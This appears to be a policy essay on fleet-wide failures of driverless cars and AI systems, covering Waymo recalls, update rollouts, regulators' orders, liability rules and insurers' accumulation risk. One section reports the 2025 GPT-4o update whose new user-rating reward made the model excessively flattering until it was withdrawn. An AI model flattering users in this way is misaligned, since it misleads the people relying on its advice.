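On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo used its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes these limits as an interim remedy while engineers worked on a permanent one. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report once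 it had that remedy and then to report every quarter.

The interim limits did not keep Waymo's cars out of flooded streets, so the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the fault was old. It probably surfaced because the cars were driving more miles, and more of those miles were in places with sudden heavy rain.

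### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it handled such closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the fleet. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed cars when they might be in one.

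Waymo's vehicles kept entering closed lanes after the repair. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, drawing on the next filing, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then issued another recall for all 4,488 vehicles.

There were 13 entries in the 38 days before the repair and 11 incidents in the 40 days after it. The repair may still have helped, since the fleet was larger in the autumn and the two filings may not count incidents in the same way. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period.

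The software covered by the June recall also dated back to 2022, but its weakness at freeway closures did not endanger road workers until Waymo expanded its driverless operations to freeways.

### Hand signals and emergency scenes

On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The collision probably exposed an old weakness that appears only in a rare combination of events. Waymo began installing a repair about four months later and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

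On 8 July NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked emergency crews and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said emergency scenes could not be dismissed as rare "edge cases" and told developers to work on the problem immediately.

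The letter asked for meetings by the end of July to hear the developers' solutions. It threatened enforcement but set no performance target or deadline for vehicles to improve. It named no company, although The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that the details point towards Waymo. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* adds that the agency has started work on national competency standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017.

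The letter doesn't give the number of incidents, and NHTSA can't get it from reports under the crash order, because operators don't have to report a blocked ambulance. The agency could require a report whenever an emergency crew has to move a driverless vehicle or wait for one, and then see whether the rate fell after the letter.

On 6 November, the day Waymo finished installing the hand signal repair, one of its cars tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Several officers had to block it with their cars, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The repair concerned officers at intersections, so it may not have covered this situation.

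### Over-the-air updates

An over-the-air update can repair a fleet, but it can also spread a fault to every machine in it. Waymo installed its school bus repair in more than 3,000 vehicles in 12 days, but the fault had also spread through an update, the August release. A bad update also preceded the crashes of Amazon's delivery drones.

The usual safeguard is to release new software to a few units first, which catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If Waymo had given the August software to 5% of its cars, they would have driven about 100,000 miles a week. At one citation per 1.2 million miles, they would have had only about a 28% chance of receiving any citations in four weeks. Waymo took about four weeks to move from the first release to broad use, and the first known violation happened a few days afterwards. The cars may also have met few school buses before the release because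 many schools close for the summer.

When an update repairs a fault, releasing it gradually leaves the fault in the units that have not yet received it. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the school bus repair. An operator can avoid much of this risk by restricting its vehicles immediately and repairing them gradually, as Waymo tried to do with floods.

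A second safeguard is for each unit to keep a copy of its previous software and return to it automatically if the new version fails to start or fails a check. This has to work without the network. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the file within 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

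An automatic return to an old software version won't be triggered by a fault that looks like normal operation. The cars that passed school buses had no broken parts or failed programs, so no internal check would have raised an alarm. Going back also restores the old version's known faults, which may include a security hole that attackers have since learned to use.

Developers can catch more of these errors by reconstructing each past failure in simulation, testing every new version against it, and blocking the release if the software repeats the mistake. Waymo's school bus and freeway faults suggest that such tests should include situations in which two sensible rules conflict. In the school bus case, avoiding delay to a bus took priority over waiting for children. In the freeway case, avoiding other hazards sometimes took priority over staying out of a construction zone. A simulation that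 involves only one of the two rules would miss the fault. These tests would also miss any situation that nobody has yet seen or imagined.

### Withdrawing an AI model update

AI developers can often return to an old version faster than robot operators can, because the model runs on their own servers. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and users soon posted examples of the model's excessive praise. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

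OpenAI attributed the flattery to several training changes that had each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, much as an operator adds a past failure to its tests.

The update reached a very large number of users in those few days, and restoring the old model could not reverse decisions that people had made on the updated model's advice. OpenAI learned of the problem from its users and investigated itself, and no regulator learned of it through a mandatory report.

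Developers of AI models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. Developers that sign the code must send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

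This rule has a gap like the one in the American crash order. The order requires a report only after a physical impact, and the EU rule requires one only after serious harm. A model that flatters millions of users may contribute to some serious harm, but the link is hard to establish in any single case, so a developer might never have to report it. A more useful rule for systems at this scale would also cover any update that a developer withdraws for safety reasons. Such withdrawals are easy to identify, and each one shows that the tests before release missed something. However, the rule might make developers slower to withdraw updates.

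### Full suspension or a narrower order

When a remedy fails or the cause is unknown, a regulator can stop the whole fleet or only its dangerous operations, and California has done both.

In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human driver had knocked the person into its path. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which stopped its whole driverless fleet in the state. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, and it accused the company of not disclosing the dragging at first. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country and recalled 950 vehicles. In 2024 it agreed to pay the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) $1.5 million because its crash reports had also left out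 the dragging.

The 11 November 2026 order against Waymo was much narrower. It barred driverless cars from California's freeways but still allowed them on other streets. New DMV rules from April 2026 allow such targeted restrictions, Freedom Bunker reports. The DMV will lift the order only when Waymo shows that its corrections work. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The DMV could not have required those restrictions, although cars in Phoenix and Miami run the same software.

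A narrow order preserves most of the benefit of a safe fleet. At spring 2026 mileage, taking every Waymo car off the road would lead to about three more serious crashes a month if people drove those miles instead. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so a freeway ban would not sacrifice any measured safety benefit.

A regulator can limit where cars drive when a fault appears only in certain places, and can limit driving by weather or speed to deal with floods. Both kinds of limit depend on the company to keep its cars within them and to describe the fault honestly. According to the DMV, Cruise had not been honest, and its fault could have caused a car to drag someone on any street, so a full suspension was easier to justify in that case. Emergency scenes can also arise on any street, so limiting where cars drive can't exclude them in advance. If repairs for that problem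 keep failing, a regulator may have to reduce the number of cars or suspend the service.

The condition for lifting an order matters as much as its scope. Waymo resumed freeway driving after its June repair, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. It is now testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the cars enter closed lanes less than once per million freeway miles, they would have to drive three million freeway miles without an entry, by the rule of three. A hundred cars, each driving as far as Waymo's usually do, would take about six months to cover that distance. Waymo could get an answer sooner by sending the cars past closed lanes on purpose, with someone ready to brake.

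## Deciding who pays when many units fail together

A recall or a freeway ban prevents further harm but doesn't compensate people already hurt. On ordinary roads, police fine drivers who break the rules, injured people sue whoever was careless, and insurers spread the cost across many customers. All three are designed for accidents that happen separately, but a single fault in a fleet can produce thousands of violations, victims and claims in one day.

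### Tickets and penalties for driverless fleets

Until July 2026, California police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation because a citation had to go to a licensed person (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026). Officers can now issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews.

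Tickets deter human drivers partly because drivers who collect enough violations lose their licences. A company with 4,000 cars will collect many violations even if its cars drive well. In Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026), Phil Koopman says a fine of several hundred dollars hardly matters to a large technology company, but a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns.

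Parking tickets already show how little small fines can achieve. They go to a vehicle's owner, so they applied to driverless cars from the start. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 of them between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, totalling $957,008, or about $115 each (Herger 2026, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*). The number rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026. Waymo's fleet also grew in that time, but the fines evidently did not persuade the company to stop parking illegally.

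California's 2028 robotaxi law sets larger penalties. The text on GovBuddy defines a fleet-wide failure as one that arises from shared software, communications, navigation or operations and disables a "substantial number" of a company's cars in one place. A city or county can sue for up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send technicians or to notify the authorities as the law requires. It can also seek up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician.

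Even if all 63 cars that workers retrieved after the San Francisco blackout had met that second condition, the penalty would have been at most $630,000. A service that gives half a million rides a week at $20 each earns that in less than half a day. The actual penalty would have been far lower, because few of those cars obstructed emergency crews. A court may also consider causes outside the company's control, such as the power cut.

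The penalty is the same for every car, so it doesn't reflect how harm grows when cars stop together and close a street. Lawmakers could make the penalty per car rise with the number stopped at once. But an operator facing very large penalties might program its cars to keep driving in uncertain situations, which could kill people.

### Costs that no claim recovers

After the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, robotaxis stalled in San Francisco's traffic lanes and shuttle buses got stuck in the same congestion. Some tow trucks needed three to four hours to remove the cars, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. If 5,000 people each lost half an hour and valued their time at $20 an hour, the delay cost them $50,000 in total but only $10 each, which is too little for anyone to hire a lawyer to recover.

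Claims for larger losses often fail in court too. American courts generally refuse negligence claims for lost money unless the claimant also suffered injury or property damage. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a leak at a gas storage site led thousands of nearby residents to move out. A shop that lost a day's trade because stopped robotaxis blocked its street would face the same obstacle. Cities have a similar problem. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that Flagstaff, Arizona, could not make a railway pay for the city's emergency response to a derailment, because no statute allowed it.

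San Francisco politicians have therefore proposed new charges. Supervisor Connie Chan is drafting a fee to reimburse the city for unnecessary emergency calls and delays, according to The Voice of San Francisco's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported a similar proposal for fines. The California Assembly Transportation Committee analysed an earlier bill that would have let cities set fees for traffic obstruction by driverless services, but it never became law.

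Reimbursement is fair but probably a weak deterrent. Suppose a fire crew costs the city $400 an hour and spends half an hour moving a robotaxi. The bill would be $200, but the main harm is that the crew was unavailable to fight a fire. A charge that covered this risk would have to be much higher, and nobody knows how high. Operators could object that a driver whose car breaks down usually pays only for the tow. Koopman would answer that excusing a company's failures when it has ten cars causes serious problems when it has thousands.

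### Liability rules in Europe and the United States

People who suffer injury or property damage can claim, but what they must prove depends on where they live.

| | European Union | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim first | Usually the maker | The vehicle's insurer | Whoever the victim sues successfully |
| What the victim must show | A defect that caused the harm | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | Usually a defect or carelessness, under state law |
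| If one fault harms thousands | No cap on the maker's total liability | Insurers pay, then claim from the maker | Punitive damages can add to the total |
| Delay from blocked streets | Not covered | Not covered | Rarely recoverable |

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the maker must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. The maker is also liable for a defect it later introduces through an update. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

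The 1985 directive let countries cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive has no such cap. It also makes the supplier of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The supplier of a language model built into 40 brands of home robot could therefore face claims from customers of all 40. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and lost data, but not lost business.

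Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, note that it may be unclear whom to blame when a highly autonomous surgical robot removes a healthy organ. Victims of self-driving car accidents in Great Britain largely avoid this problem. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself must compensate the victim. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. The rule covers only vehicles officially recognised as self-driving.

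This rule protects victims well, but it leaves insurers with the risk that one cause leads to many claims. If a bad update made 10,000 cars crash, their insurers would pay the victims first and then all try to recover the money from the same maker. If the maker went bankrupt, the insurers would bear most of the loss. The Act limits payments for property damage to £1.2 million per accident and counts "causally related" accidents as one, so an insurer might argue that the crashes were a single accident. It is unclear whether crashes on different streets are causally related just because the cars received the same update.

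American claims depend mostly on state law. Courts have long disagreed about whether software alone is a product, but driving software is part of a car, which is one. In many states the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which may require experts to examine the code. Once one victim has shown this, others can reuse much of the evidence, so later claims become cheaper.

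Punitive damages can make American lawsuits very expensive for makers. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $240 million over a 2019 crash that involved Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road*, most of the award was punitive, and Tesla's marketing had contributed to an inattentive driver's false sense of security. A hundred such awards after one bad update would total $24 billion, although courts would probably reduce repeated punishments for the same conduct.

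Business customers may recover much less than they lost because their contracts limit what a supplier owes. After CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers in 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions.

### Why insurers fear a shared cause

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1,000. On average it pays 100 claims a year, or $100,000. The table compares two such insurers, one whose customers' losses are independent and one whose customers all depend on a single system that fails for everyone in one year out of 100.

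| | Independent losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Typical year | $80,000 to $120,000 | Nothing |
| Money needed to survive all but one year in 1,000 | About $130,000 | $10 million |
| Premium per customer | About $11 | About $90 |

The premiums include the 8% a year that investors are assumed to want on the money the insurer keeps in reserve, but not its running costs. When failures share a cause, that return costs $800,000 a year, eight times the average loss. Many customers would refuse to pay $90 to insure against an average loss of $10. An insurer that charged $11 could look very profitable for decades, then go bankrupt in a day if many units failed together.

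Insurers call this *accumulation risk*, and they already accept it for hurricanes. A storm hits one region, so reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) can diversify across places such as Florida and Japan. But a faulty AI model can harm a bakery in Ohio and a clinic in Spain at the same time. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports the reinsurance broker's warning that such losses could spread quickly across industries and countries and would be hard to model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adds that a storm's damage depends on measurable physical strength, which has no clear equivalent for a faulty model.

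A shared cause also leads to disputes over how much an insurer owes. Many policies limit the payment for each "occurrence". If an update causes 100 crashes at $1 million each and the limit is $5 million, the insurer owes $5 million if the update counts as one occurrence. It could owe $100 million if each crash counts as a separate occurrence, unless the policy also caps the yearly total. After the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, the leaseholder and its insurers spent years in court over whether the two plane strikes were one occurrence or two.

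### Exclusions, low limits and new policies

In November 2025, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American were asking American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault at an AI supplier that caused a thousand losses at once. Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded events that could cause "widespread" incidents. Such a policy covers a customer for its own chatbot's mistake, but not if the same mistake hits every company that uses the model.

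In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to injury, property damage and harms such as defamation (Insurance Journal, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. State regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of such filings, according to Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

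A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited so far, and AIG told regulators in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to use its own. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times.

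Robotaxis may largely escape these exclusions for now. The law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) places their accidents under ordinary general or product liability insurance. However, Verisk's definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create "content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An insurer might argue that this definition covers a home robot that runs on a language model.

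New insurance for AI is available, but only in small amounts. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The Wall Street Journal article reports that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells that much. Some insurers are trying policies that pay a fixed sum when a specified AI failure happens, according to the Geneva Association, an insurance research body. Fixed sums make the insurer's largest loss easier to calculate, but they may fall far short of the customer's loss.

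*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges accumulation risk from AI to be low or manageable with exclusions for now, because most uses are still narrow, but expects this to change quickly. The CrowdStrike failure suggests who would pay. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this. Insurers survived the failure easily because their customers bore most of the loss.

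### When the worst case exceeds a company's assets

In theory, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will buy every safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell showed why this fails when the company can't pay, a problem he called the "judgment proof problem".

Suppose the hypothetical company whose model runs in 20 million home hubs has assets of $50 million. Each year there is a 1% chance that a bad update causes $1 billion in damage, an average of $10 million a year. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would prevent this damage. The safeguard is worthwhile for society, but the company can lose at most its $50 million, an average of $500,000 a year, so it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Only a company with more than $200 million to lose would have a financial reason to buy it.

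Liability should restrain a richer company better. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 and could pay for almost any plausible road accident. But victims usually can't collect from a parent company unless it was at fault or chooses to pay. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, and a parent could similarly stop funding a subsidiary whose debts had become too large. Even the largest AI developers may be unable to cover their potential liabilities, which insurers quoted in the Wall Street Journal article put in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

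Lawmakers could require insurance for the full worst case. The hub company would then pay a premium of at least $10 million a year, and an insurer that understood the risk would charge less if the company bought the $2 million safeguard. Insurers already test AI systems before they cover them. But an insurer that covers $50 million of a possible $1 billion has a reason to worry only about the first $50 million of losses, and nobody now sells coverage for the rest.

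Some industry officials want the US government to cover losses above what companies can insure. A free guarantee would further weaken companies' reasons for caution. The nuclear industry offers a better model. Since 1957, American law has combined private insurance with limits on what reactor operators owe. Operators now buy about $500 million of cover per site and must also contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, which brings the total cover to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. A similar fund for AI would be weaker if the same fault bankrupted several members.

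Liability helps restrain frequent, scattered harm, because the company pays often enough to learn from it. Limits on growth and tests before each expansion are more reliable against a rare fleet-wide failure, because they don't depend on the company having money left afterwards. Liability and growth limits can be combined by tying a fleet's permitted size to what its operator can pay. California requires robotaxi makers to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, however many cars they run, and Cruise reportedly paid more than that to a single pedestrian dragged by one of its cars. If the requirement were $100,000 per car, a fleet of 50 would still need to show $5 million, but a fleet of 4,000 would need to show $400 million.
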